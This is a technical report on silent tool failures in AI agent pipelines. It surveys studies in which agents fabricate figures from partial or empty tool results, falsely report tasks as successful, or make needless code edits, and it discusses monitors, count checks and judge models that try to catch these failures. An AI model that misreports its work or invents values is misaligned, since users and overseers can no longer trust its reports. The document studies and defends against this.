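All four calls returned HTTP status 200 with no error. Call 1 used the service's own terms and returned 28,417 vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. Call 2 used a reasonable synonym that the service doesn't recognise, and returned nobody. Call 3 wrote the range with a hyphen instead of the comma the service requires. Its result was identical to that of call 4, which had no range, so the server evidently ignored the range.

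An agent that made only call 2 might report that no such vice presidents exist. The result of call 3 is harder to doubt because 160,884 is a plausible number, but most of those records don't match the requested company size.

Li and colleagues used the same comparison to test other services. For each parameter, they sent one request without it, one with a valid value, and others with altered values, such as a synonym, a plural or different punctuation. If an altered value gave the same result as no value, the server had dropped it. They scored 219 altered values at 27 vendors.

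The outcome of sending an invalid value depended on whether the API's schema, its machine-readable description, stated which values were allowed. Excluding values that the server interpreted correctly, all 111 invalid values that the schema ruled out produced an error, while 44 of the 61 ruled out only by the written description failed silently.

Of the 111 errors, 110 came from Monid, the service through which the requests reached many vendors' APIs. Its validator rejected those requests before they got to a vendor. The result therefore shows how useful a precise schema is, but not how the vendors would have handled the same mistakes. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid's operator.

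They then gave twelve models tasks in ordinary English. One service accepts at least 18 department names, but its description gives only one example, `executive`. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a name the service didn't recognise, and it returned no results. After the researchers added the accepted names to the schema, the same models chose an unrecognised name in none of 89 attempts.

The researchers let the models continue to a final answer to see what users would learn from such a failure. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The models tried another value in only 11 of these, and none of the new values worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure, such as 5 to 7 million engineers at US companies. Many answers included a caveat, but 26 reported no matches without any caveat.

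The comparison method can't detect every misunderstanding. When the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for `used` cars in all 23 attempts, because the description listed only used and new. The service returned 21 plausible results, and nothing in the response showed that the search hadn't been limited to certified cars.

### Where the information is lost

Several components can lose information before a result reaches the model. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) traced such losses in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. The agent calls a wrapper, a small program that connects ToolUniverse to an outside database, and the wrapper calls the database's API.

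A language model compared the documentation, websites, APIs and bug reports of 63 databases and similar resources, and listed possible failures. An agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite then ran queries designed to trigger each one. If the first query triggered the failure, the agent ran four more, and a second agent judged the outcomes. Two authors rechecked 15 of the resources by hand, covering 198 test cases, and confirmed 91 failures.

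Singh and colleagues sorted the failures by where they arose.

| Where it arose | Example |
|---|---|
| Database | AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, lists a genome database as a habitat |
| API, feature missing | ChIP-Atlas offers an analysis on its website that its API lacks |
| API, feature incomplete | AMPSphere's API omits the predicted activity of each peptide |
| Wrapper, feature missing | No wrapper returns AMPSphere's overall statistics |
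| Wrapper, feature incomplete | The wrapper for BV-BRC, a genome database, drops the fields for genome quality |
| Agent can't use the result | None confirmed |
| Agent misreads the result | The agent took a logarithmic score from ChIP-Atlas for a raw count |

Of the 91 failures, 52 came from the API and 25 from the wrapper, so most arose before the model received anything. A more capable model might notice a missing field, but it couldn't recover the field from the result. A careless programmer could also write a wrapper that turns a tool's quota error into an empty result.

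These figures aren't failure rates, because the audit began with differences between websites, APIs and wrappers, where it was likely to find failures. Its definition is also broad enough to include analyses that the API has never offered. Those are real gaps, but they differ from calls that fail and appear to succeed.

Truncated results fit the narrower definition better. EMDB, an archive of electron microscopy data, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000. An agent that treats those as the full set will undercount. Singh and colleagues observed that their agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused authorisation, but often did not mention possible truncation. They give no count of these omissions.

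### How partial data becomes a confident answer

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured more precisely what agents do with damaged results. They built a test environment with real files, small databases and a local web server, and wrote 30 tasks, each with a second route to the answer. They injected nine types of fault, including timeouts, locked databases, denied permissions and results with missing rows. Four agents attempted each task three times with each applicable fault, for a total of 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

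A judge model compared each final answer with the known solution. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Agent's model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
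| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |

"Fabricated" also covers wrong answers that the agent did not invent. In one example, an agent received only half the rows of a sales table, added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000 without any warning to the user. The correct total was $48,750.

The fabrication rate varied widely with the type of fault. Runs ended in fabrication 38.3% of the time when rows were missing, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied access to a file. Of the runs with denied access, 78.1% ended in an honest failure.

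Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion". The agent accepts faulty data the first time it arrives, without repeating the call or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on it. In the sales example, nothing in the shortened table shows that half of it is missing, so the agent has no obvious reason to try again. In 554 of the 609 runs where the fault produced partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

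The researchers also argue that repeated failures don't cause agents to fabricate. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a call that returns a shortened table doesn't visibly fail, so runs with shortened tables fall mostly into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate.

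A more controlled test supports the explanation better. The researchers kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned, with 324 runs for each version. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, but in only 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial.

Fabrication across all faults rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when the researchers removed written reasoning and had agents choose actions directly. An instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, but it did not help when rows were missing. Fabrication in those cases went from 38% to 40%, probably because the agents didn't realise their data was incomplete.

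### A second model as monitor

Kaynar and colleagues then added a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a monitor. Once an error has appeared in a run, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent an instruction, for example to stop repeating a call that can't succeed. Before the agent submits its final answer, the answer also goes through four checks:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results, and objects if none of them appears there.
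2. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. For a sum, average or count, code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved.
4. The monitor model checks whether the answer addresses the original question.

After an objection, the agent can revise its answer once and resubmit it. The recalculation runs before the first check can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any single tool result.

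An earlier version of the monitor relied on a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. The model could not independently verify the answers, so the researchers moved most of the checking into code.

The new monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Most of the gain in correct answers came from the Llama agents. Claude Haiku fabricated less, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. The step-by-step supervision added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, for an agent that took 11 steps, so it would use up a quota faster.

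The monitor helped least with missing rows, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of 324 such runs because it starts only after an error appears. The final checks can miss the problem too. For example, code that recalculates revenue from the half of the table that arrived also gets $32,000 and accepts the answer.

Models were also unreliable judges when they had to classify behaviour. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort 216 runs into categories such as retry loop, drift from the goal and fabrication. The two chose the same category for only 67% of runs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.58. When the models compared each final answer with the correct one and labelled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94% of runs, with a kappa of 0.91. Agreement doesn't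 prove that a label is right, because two models can make the same mistake. But a study's failure rates mean little if they change with the choice of judge, which is a reason to prefer tasks with known answers.

### Checking a count

Even when no solution is available, some results can be checked against each other. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes SilentGuard, which does this in the software that runs the agent's tools. One of its checks uses a simple rule. The number of records that meet a condition, plus the number that don't, must equal the total:

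N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue of 400 tissue samples includes 150 human samples, of which 40 are skin. An agent queries the catalogue for the number of human skin samples. SilentGuard sends two extra queries, one for human samples that aren't skin and one for all human samples. If the API applies its filters correctly, the skin and non-skin counts add up to the human total (40 + 110 = 150).

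Suppose the documentation gives the wrong name for the tissue filter, and the API ignores filters it doesn't recognise. The agent queries for human skin samples and gets 150. SilentGuard then queries for human samples that aren't skin and also gets 150, because the API ignores that filter too. The two counts add up to 300, but there are only 150 human samples in total, so SilentGuard can detect an error without having the correct answer. It repeats the test for each condition in the query, and it retries a failed request once before acting.

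The check can't catch an error that doesn't change the total. Suppose the API matches the beginning of a word or phrase, so that "skin" also finds 15 samples labelled "skin tumour". It then returns 55 for skin and 95 for everything else, which add up to 150, so the wrong count passes. The check also can't detect a condition the agent forgot to include.

Correct counts can also fail to add up. If 10 of 150 human samples have no tissue recorded, a database that splits the samples into two groups by tissue may leave those 10 out of both and return 40 and 100. The total may also change between queries if people are adding records.

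### Reporting a number after a warning

The researchers tested SilentGuard on a catalogue of 400 records with six kinds of silent fault. Seven open-weight models each attempted 36 counting tasks twice for each kind of fault. The table shows the average share of wrong answers and the range across models.

| What happened when the check failed | Wrong answers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there was no check | 74.0% | 32–87% |
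| The agent received a warning | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| The agent received a warning and could answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| The software withheld the number | 1.7% | 0–3.7% |

A plain warning barely helped, although many agents took it into account somewhat. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and they mentioned the warning in 40% of their wrong answers. A separate judge model, which had access to the results of the extra queries, flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs. In 77.4% of the runs it flagged, the agent reported the suspect count anyway.

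Allowing agents to give no number made a large difference, which suggests that many had acted as if they had to provide one. But when there was no check, 73.3% of answers were still wrong under a general instruction to be cautious that also let agents give no number. The agents needed both a reason to distrust the number and permission not to report it.

Not every model ignores a warning. When three of OpenAI's newer models were given the same test, a warning cut the rate of wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 53.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and it rose from 59.0% to 63.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Withholding the number brought the rate below 2% for all three.

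Withholding prevents wrong answers but rarely produces correct ones. For the open-weight models, correct answers under silent faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agent usually had to say that it couldn't determine the count. The 1.7% also applies only to faults that the check could detect. When the researchers later wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the software without a model, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

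Real services have similar faults. The researchers sent test queries to 15 public research APIs and found at least one silent fault in 11 of them. One API ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count 691 times too high. They also gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name changed. Without protection, 89.8% of the answers were wrong, and SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3%. But rejecting any parameter not on the API's published list reduced it to 21.0%, so the count check did not improve the result in this test.

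### How far this applies to a spent quota

These results are relevant when a tool, such as a paid search service, exhausts its own quota, or when a parent agent receives a failed subagent's output as a tool result. They don't apply when the agent's own model has run out of quota, because then no model is running. Most of the injected faults were also something other than exhausted quotas, such as missing rows, ignored filters and wrong values.

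The evidence is fairly reassuring when the tool reports the refusal as an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made every call fail. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated an unsupported value or gave a false reason for declining. When the tool returned `status: error`, none of 172 answers was dishonest. When the status was `ok` but the value had been replaced by `[REDACTED]`, 45.3% of answers were dishonest.

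Other experiments found a similar gap. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), six models treated 91.3% of explicit errors as problems, but only 58.8% of plausible wrong values. The models also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no injected fault. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents reused a value from a failed tool in 42.2% of cases when the failure was hidden, but never when the tool returned an error.

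An error message doesn't always prevent fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues still counted 16.0% of answers as fabricated after an explicit denial. Their agents had other ways to obtain the data and could make mistakes using them, whereas Sethi's had only one tool, which always failed.

When a wrapper turns an API's refusal into an empty result, estimates of how often models give false answers vary widely. Sethi and colleagues found that 8.1% of answers to an empty result were dishonest, while Kaynar and colleagues found fabrication in 19.8% of runs with empty results. In SilentProbe, 41% of answers wrongly reported that no records existed, and 12% contained an invented figure.

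The tasks probably explain much of the difference. An account must have a balance, but a search for people or records can legitimately find nothing. SilentProbe is therefore the closest comparison for an agent whose search service has run out of quota, although its empty results came from unrecognised terms.

A wrapper might also return the error message as ordinary text. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), a paper on a set of add-ons for agents, warns that agents often mistake messages such as "Service under maintenance" for correct answers, but gives no rate. Sethi and colleagues found that a short addition to the prompt cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87% across disguised failures in general. The addition listed what counted as a failure, including an empty result, and required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. Like the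 permission to answer "cannot be determined", this gave the model an accepted way to report that it had no value.

Some researchers inject quota-related errors. In the test in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 20% of injected faults were HTTP 429 errors and 2% were empty responses. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also lists rate limits and empty responses as separate faults. None of the experiments described here tests a wrapper that turns a rate-limit error into an empty response. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that serve language models, classes a 429 as a "loud" failure, but a model that receives only an empty list gets no indication that an error occurred.

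An exhausted quota also blocks calls for longer than many injected faults do. Kraishan's faults occurred once, and later calls worked normally. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) classes rate limits as temporary errors, and its added guidance for such errors tells the model that repeating the same call should succeed. If a monthly quota has run out, that advice would lead the agent to repeat calls that will keep failing.

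SilentGuard's count check is particularly weak at detecting exhausted quotas. Its extra queries use up the quota faster, and if the wrapper turns every refusal into a count of zero, the check passes. For the skin samples, all three queries would return zero, and 0 + 0 = 0. To catch the error, the software would also have to check whether the total is plausible, since a catalogue with 150 human samples can't suddenly have none.

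## Detecting runs that did no work

A false completion triggers no alert, so people discover it only when they notice that the work is missing. Beni followed a link to a pull request and found nothing in it, and a code review revealed that GZA's branch was empty. Wu documented 22 silent failures that occurred in one system over eight weeks in spring 2026.

### Who noticed 22 silent failures

The system is a personal assistant that exchanges messages with its owner over WhatsApp and Discord. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, including nightly digests, and uses models from eight providers. By the end of the study it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. In each incident, something failed in daily use while the automatic indicators still showed success. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error went unnoticed.

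| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | 1 | A command that exists on the Linux development machine was missing on the Mac |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran in a fallback mode for five days |
| Error swallowed or stripped of its cause | 5 | A spent quota reached the owner as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
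| Fabrication from polluted input | 4 | A model received error messages as if they were news and wrote about a "platform crisis" |
| Missed step or blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody added it to the schedule |

In the quota incident, daytime jobs had used up a backup provider's free allowance, so the evening digest failed two days in a row. The provider's response included the reason, but three successive programs each dropped part of it. The owner received an alert but could not act on it, so the failure was silent only under Wu's broader definition.

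Another incident was closer to a false completion. When a weekly review job's model call failed, the job fell back on a text filter that collected leftover headings, then recorded that a model had written the review. The reviews looked plausible enough that the failure went unnoticed for weeks.

The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 60-day case, macOS was blocking a backup program from accessing an external disk. It also blocked the tools the operators used to investigate. Those tools returned empty output, which the operators' diagnostic software recorded as normal. A scanner has the same fault if it reports a file as clean without having read it.

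People reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or an analysis never arrived. Unit tests caught almost none, partly because Wu chose silent incidents as cases, and a failure that a test caught never became one.

Wu also reviewed whether automatic checks could have caught the first 15 incidents. The checks that existed beforehand would have prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring. In 12 cases, the original checks missed the failure because nobody had thought to test for that kind.

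These figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner. They exclude failures that nobody has noticed, and Wu classified the incidents with Claude's help, without independent reviewers. The 70% is therefore a poor guide to other systems, particularly a company's overnight queue whose output nobody reads. The audit result is more likely to apply elsewhere, because any check covers only the failures its author anticipated.

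*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a later attempt to automate the owner's reading. The program applies five text rules to the assistant's output and calls a model as judge when a rule fires. The rules caught all six known examples and flagged none of four clean ones, but they missed all four examples of a new kind. Sixteen of the 24 incidents in the enlarged collection had produced no text for such a program to read. The program raised no alarms in 12 days of live use, so Wu could not calculate how many of its alarms would be real.

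### Why a closing message is weak evidence

Agents often report success when they have failed, so reading the agent's closing message is the easiest check but not a reliable one. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the state of the databases they were supposed to change. In the AppWorld benchmark, agents handle email, payments and shopping, and some record "success" or "fail" at the end. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, 75.8% had recorded "success". The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

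An agent's closing message is useful evidence only if the message would have been different had the agent not done the work. Suppose half of all runs fail, and agents report success after every successful run and after 76% of failed ones. A report of success then raises the chance that the work was done from 50% to only about 57%. A report of failure is much stronger evidence, because in this example agents report failure only after failed runs.

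The rate of false claims varies widely by task. In a second benchmark, which simulates customer service, Advani counted 45% of failures on airline tasks as false claims of success, but only 3% on telecom tasks. The simulated customer could check the result independently in the telecom tasks, which may explain the difference, although one such setting can't prove it.

The rate can also vary between repetitions of one task. One developer had a browser agent running Llama 3.3 log in to a test website, then used separate code to check whether the page showed a "Logout" link. In 34 of 89 runs, the agent failed but reported success. It had logged in, correctly taken the link as proof, and then clicked it, which logged it out. Across eight sessions with the same code and prompt, the share of such runs ranged from 10% to 60%, so a test of ten runs would have given a poor estimate. When the developer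 broke the login session halfway through, a different model, Mistral Small, reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. As with faulty tools, a visible failure was easier for the model to report.

Asking a second model to read the transcript doesn't solve the problem. Advani tested five models as judges on the customer-service runs, and none had an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC measures how well a judge's scores separate failed runs from good ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as proof that the task was complete. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), a judge made the opposite error and called 99% of runs failures.

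If the quota runs out, the runner may have no closing message to judge, or it may keep a sentence from an earlier call. In either case, the runner needs information that doesn't depend on the model's description of its work.

### Signals a runner can check

Most runners can collect seven signals without calling another model.

| Warning sign | What it catches | What it misses | What it wrongly flags |
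|---|---|---|---|
| Few or no output tokens | A refused first call | A refusal after several good calls | Short answers; services that don't report usage |
| Few stream events | A response that ended without content | An error after a long stretch of text | Short answers; services that send text in large pieces |
| Short duration | An agent that stopped at once | An agent that retried for several minutes first | Small tasks |
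| No tool calls | An agent that never opened the code | An agent that read the code but didn't change it | Questions the model can answer from the prompt |
| No files changed | A coding task with no result | A wrong or pointless edit | Tasks that rightly change nothing |
| No tests run | A claim of passing tests without a test run | Tests that don't cover the change | Edits to documentation; projects that test later |
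| Items missing from the results | A scan that skipped files | Records with no real content | Items left out on purpose |

Tokens, events, duration and tool calls measure activity, not useful work. Beni's empty run was long and had many recorded output tokens, so a minimum for either would not have flagged it. These signals can also conflict. The blank runs in *Cursor SDK / Composer 2.5* could show output tokens but had hardly any stream events, while a healthy run from about the same time had many.

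Run duration and transcript length are especially unreliable signals across different kinds of task. Naagarajan and Streif found that failing agents produced longer transcripts than successful ones on airline tasks but slightly shorter ones on retail tasks. A runner should therefore compare each run with earlier runs of the same kind instead of using one limit for all runs.

*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, IBM Research, 2025) found that the numbers of steps and tool calls were more useful than duration for detecting failures. But the researchers had labelled a run as abnormal if it used any tool or agent more than once, so the labels partly depended on the number of calls. By that rule, the bug fix in `auth.ts` would be abnormal because the agent ran the tests twice. The failures their detectors missed were mostly short runs that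 resembled normal ones, and a run cut off by a spent quota can look the same.

Counting read-only tool calls separately from those that make changes helps detect runs that did no work. In AppWorld, agents that falsely claimed success typically read data without modifying it. However, a runner that counts only file editor calls as changes will wrongly flag a coding agent that edits files through the command line.

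The state of the repository is a better guide to whether a run did work than the type of call. Beni's runner now counts the commits that are on the task's branch but not on the main branch. If the agent edited files but didn't commit them, the count would be zero, so the runner saves any uncommitted changes before counting. If a retry reuses a branch from an earlier attempt, the old commits make an empty run look productive. Comparing the branch with its state when the run began avoids this.

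*The Coding Agent Failure Taxonomy* (2026) suggests searching the session log for test commands to check whether tests ran. Its sample search looks for `pytest`, `jest`, `cargo test` and `go test`. It would miss `make test`, and it would count `pip install pytest`, which runs no tests. It also searches all of a day's sessions together, so it can miss a session that ran no tests if another session did. The test program's exit code is more informative. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, pytest returns 0 if all tests passed and 5 if it found no tests to run.

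For scans and digests, the runner can compare the items it sent with the items that came back. In Wu's assistant, the footer of one digest listed 19 sources as analysed when four of them had never reached the model. But matching totals aren't enough, because a record may have no real content. Over about five months, two jobs in the same system saved 327 notes that contained only a misplaced command-line option, and reported success each time. The operator found the fault while checking something else, when a count that should have been positive came back as zero.

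### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alarms if the failure is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 runs (2%) are false completions. A rule that flags unusually short runs catches 80% of the false completions (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 16 false completions and 49 good runs.

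The rule flags 16 of the 20 false completions and 49 of the 980 good runs. That makes 65 alarms, of which only 16, or about 25%, are real. In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are false completions, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The runner could also check a second signal, a missing token count for the final call, with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It could then raise an alarm only when both signals are present, or when at least one is.

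| Rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | False completions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run only | 16 | 49 | 25% | 4 |
| Both signals | 12 | 5 | 71% | 8 |
| Either signal | 19 | 142 | 12% | 1 |

Requiring both signals makes each alarm much more likely to be correct, but misses 8 of the 20 false completions. Accepting either signal catches nearly all of them but raises 142 false alarms.

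These results assume that the two signals are independent within each group of runs. Among good runs, short ones must be no more likely than long ones to lack a token count, and the same must hold among false completions. The assumption is reasonable for good runs if counts go missing for an unrelated reason, such as a service that sometimes omits them. It would be wrong if the second signal were a low token count, because small tasks produce short runs that use few tokens. In the worst case, all 49 short but good runs would also have the second signal. Requiring both signals would then produce 61 alarms, of which only 12 (20%) would be real, which is worse than using the first rule alone.

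A refused first call causes both a short run and a missing token count. Because these two signs tend to occur together in false completions, the combined rule would probably catch more than 12 of the 20 false completions.

A developer can test whether the signals are independent using a sample of runs confirmed as good. If they are independent, both signals should appear in about 0.5% of those runs (5% of 10%). If the figure is much higher, the developer shouldn't multiply the rates.

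Published accuracy figures can mislead for the same reason. In Pathak and colleagues' smaller dataset, 93% of the best detector's alarms were real, but nearly two thirds of the runs were failures. The results imply that the detector flagged about 12% of the runs that hadn't failed. If only 2% of runs failed and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 14% of its alarms would be real. Naagarajan and Streif did a similar calculation for their own detector, which reads a model's internal states and so isn't available to most customers of a hosted model. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, 25% of its alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. They recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first.

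False alarms take time to read and can also cause finished work to be repeated or discarded. *When Exit Codes Lie* (Bob, 2026) describes a session that committed and pushed two fixes but was recorded as a failure because the agent program ended with exit code 126. Automatically repeating every such session would mean paying for the work twice and might apply it twice. In Wu's system, a quality check discarded a sound report because the check had not been updated for a change in output format four months earlier.

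### Tasks that rightly change nothing

The most awkward false alarms come from tasks where the correct result is no change. Somebody may already have fixed the bug, or a weekly dependency check may find everything up to date. In both cases the repository ends up unchanged, just as it does after a refused API call.

Agents often make edits when the right answer is to change nothing. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. Depending on the model, the agents changed working code in 35% to 65% of cases. A runner that treats every unchanged repository as a failure would reject the right answer on these tasks, and each retry would give the agent another chance to make a needless edit.

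Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases. Telling it to reproduce the bug first lowered this to 47.5%, while telling it to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or leave the code alone raised it to 88.5%. Explicitly allowing inaction helped, as it did with agents that could answer "cannot be determined".

But the same instruction also made agents stop more often when work remained. In 150 other tasks, an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code unchanged in 77.3% of these with the plain prompt and in 93.6% with the new one. A runner therefore can't accept "nothing to do" without a reason it can check.

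In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on a repository automatically, an agent that finds nothing to do must call a tool named `noop` (short for "no operation") with a brief explanation. According to the standard instruction, reproduced in Apache's *Fix issue triage github action (#13312)*, failing to call any output tool is the most common cause of failure in these workflows. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* also lists separate reports for a missing tool, missing data and incomplete work.

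This arrangement works well for detecting an exhausted quota. An empty response contains no tool call, so it can't contain a `noop`, and the system treats a run with no declared output as a failure. A transport fault can look like an agent with nothing to add, but it would have to produce a spurious tool call to look like an agent that gave a reason for doing nothing.

GitHub (2026) gives an example of a good declaration. An agent that reviews a project's architecture used three turns, 5.5 minutes and 123,000 tokens to find that it had nothing to do. It reported that no Go or JavaScript source files had changed in the last 24 hours. A runner can confirm this from the repository's history with one command, whereas "No problems found" would be much harder to check.

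For a bug that is already fixed, the agent could name the commit that fixed it and a test that now passes. The runner can look up the commit and run the test. For a security review with no findings, the agent could list the files it reviewed, and the runner can compare that list with the one it sent and with the log of files the agent opened. This rules out a review that never took place, but doesn't prove that the review was thorough.

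A declaration without such a check can be false or misplaced. *gh-aw treats a comment-based review verdict as successful* (samuelkahessay, 2026) describes an agent in this system that was supposed to review a pull request in April 2026 but couldn't read it, because all three of its ways of reaching the code had failed. The agent explained this in a comment with the verdict "REQUEST_CHANGES". Its instructions gave it no separate way to report that the review had not happened. The comment had the required format, so the workflow recorded a completed review. The same report mentions an earlier case in which the system accepted a `noop` from an agent that had never read its intended input.

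### Signs across many runs

An exhausted quota usually affects every agent on the account, so it can be easier to detect from the pattern across runs than from any single run. Suppose four agents work through a queue of 200 tasks overnight and each task takes about ten minutes, so the runner starts a new task roughly every two and a half minutes. After 60 tasks the quota runs out, and each later run ends after five seconds with an empty answer. The runner now starts 48 tasks a minute and gets through the remaining 140 in about three minutes, and a chart of completed tasks counts all of them.

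Many short runs that start within the same minute are therefore a strong warning sign. The failures also raise the base rate of false completions, to 140 of the 200 runs that night. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as before, the rule for short runs now gives 112 real alarms and 3 false ones, so about 97% of its alarms are real, compared with 25% when the failures were rare.

The burst can also help locate runs that started normally but failed when the quota ran out. Up to four agents were partway through a task at that point. Their runs may show plenty of tokens, tool calls and even changed files, so the signals for a single run can miss them. Their last successful model calls came just before the burst, so the runner can use that timing to make a short list of tasks for someone to check by hand.

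Scheduled jobs can produce a similar pattern for harmless reasons. If 50 checks start at midnight and most find nothing new, most of the 50 runs will be short and end at about the same time. To tell the two cases apart, it helps to compare the runs with the same hour on earlier days and look for declared reasons. A burst can be hard to see if the limit applies to only one model or provider, so the runner should group runs by both. A single agent working on a single task doesn't produce a burst.

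Operators can also compare the runner's log with the provider's usage record. If the runner recorded 140 completed tasks in three minutes and the provider billed almost no tokens for that period, the tasks can't all have involved a working model. Usage data may arrive several minutes late, so this comparison works better as a check at the end of the night than as an immediate alarm.

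## Preventing false completion

Preventing most false completions requires changes to three pieces of code. The transport has to report what happened to each model call, the agent loop has to stop only on a response that arrived in full, and the runner has to find evidence of work before it marks a task done. Changing the transport alone would not have caught Beni's empty branch, where every call succeeded. The runner can detect that work is missing, but without the transport's report it can't determine whether to wait for a quota or fix a prompt.

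### Six outcomes instead of a string

In the faulty code at the start, `call_model` returned the same empty object whether the model had nothing to add or the provider had refused the call. A repaired version returns one of six labelled outcomes and never a bare string.

| Outcome | When the transport returns it | What the software does next |
|---|---|---|
| `COMPLETE` | The response arrived whole, with a recognised stop reason | Runs the tools, or ends the loop |
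| `INCOMPLETE` | The stream broke partway, or the model hit a limit or paused | Keeps the whole parts and continues, a few times at most |
| `REFUSED` | The provider or a safety filter rejected this request for its content, format or permissions | Never resends it unchanged |
| `RETRYABLE` | A short rate limit, overload or lost connection, with no output yet | Waits and resends |
| `QUOTA_SPENT` | A quota or spend cap is used up, or the balance is empty | Stops until the reset or a payment |
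| `UNKNOWN` | Anything else | Counts it as a failure and keeps the raw response |

In simplified code, for a provider that uses Anthropic's stop reasons:

```python
def call_model(messages):                            # transport
    reply = http_post(API_URL, messages)
    if reply.status != 200:
        return classify(reply.error)

    message, error = read_stream(reply)              # no message_stop is an error too
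    if error:
        outcome = classify(error)
        if outcome.kind == RETRYABLE and message.parts:
            outcome.kind = INCOMPLETE                # resending could repeat a tool call
        outcome.message = message
        return outcome

    if message.stop_reason in {"end_turn", "tool_use"}:
        return Outcome(COMPLETE, message)
    if message.stop_reason in {"max_tokens", "pause_turn",
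                               "model_context_window_exceeded"}:
        return Outcome(INCOMPLETE, message)
    if message.stop_reason == "refusal":
        return Outcome(REFUSED, message)
    return Outcome(UNKNOWN, message)
```

The function `classify` holds the provider's error codes, so a change to them affects only one place. It also reads the reset time, if the provider sends one. The most important line is the last, which returns `UNKNOWN` rather than a finished answer when a provider introduces a new stop reason or a gateway returns status 200 with only an empty string. How to Build Harness' *Stop Reasons & When to Loop* shows the same choice in an existing agent, whose code throws an error for any stop reason it doesn't list.

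Some toolkits already return typed results. ClaudeAgentSDK, an Elixir library, returns a transport failure as an error with a named reason, such as `:timeout`, according to its *Error Handling Guide*. This helps only if the calling code stops on an error. Genkit's *Agent error handling* says the toolkit reports a failed turn with an explicit finish reason and an error. If the calling code doesn't return after handling that error, it goes on to print the message text, which is an empty string when no model answered.

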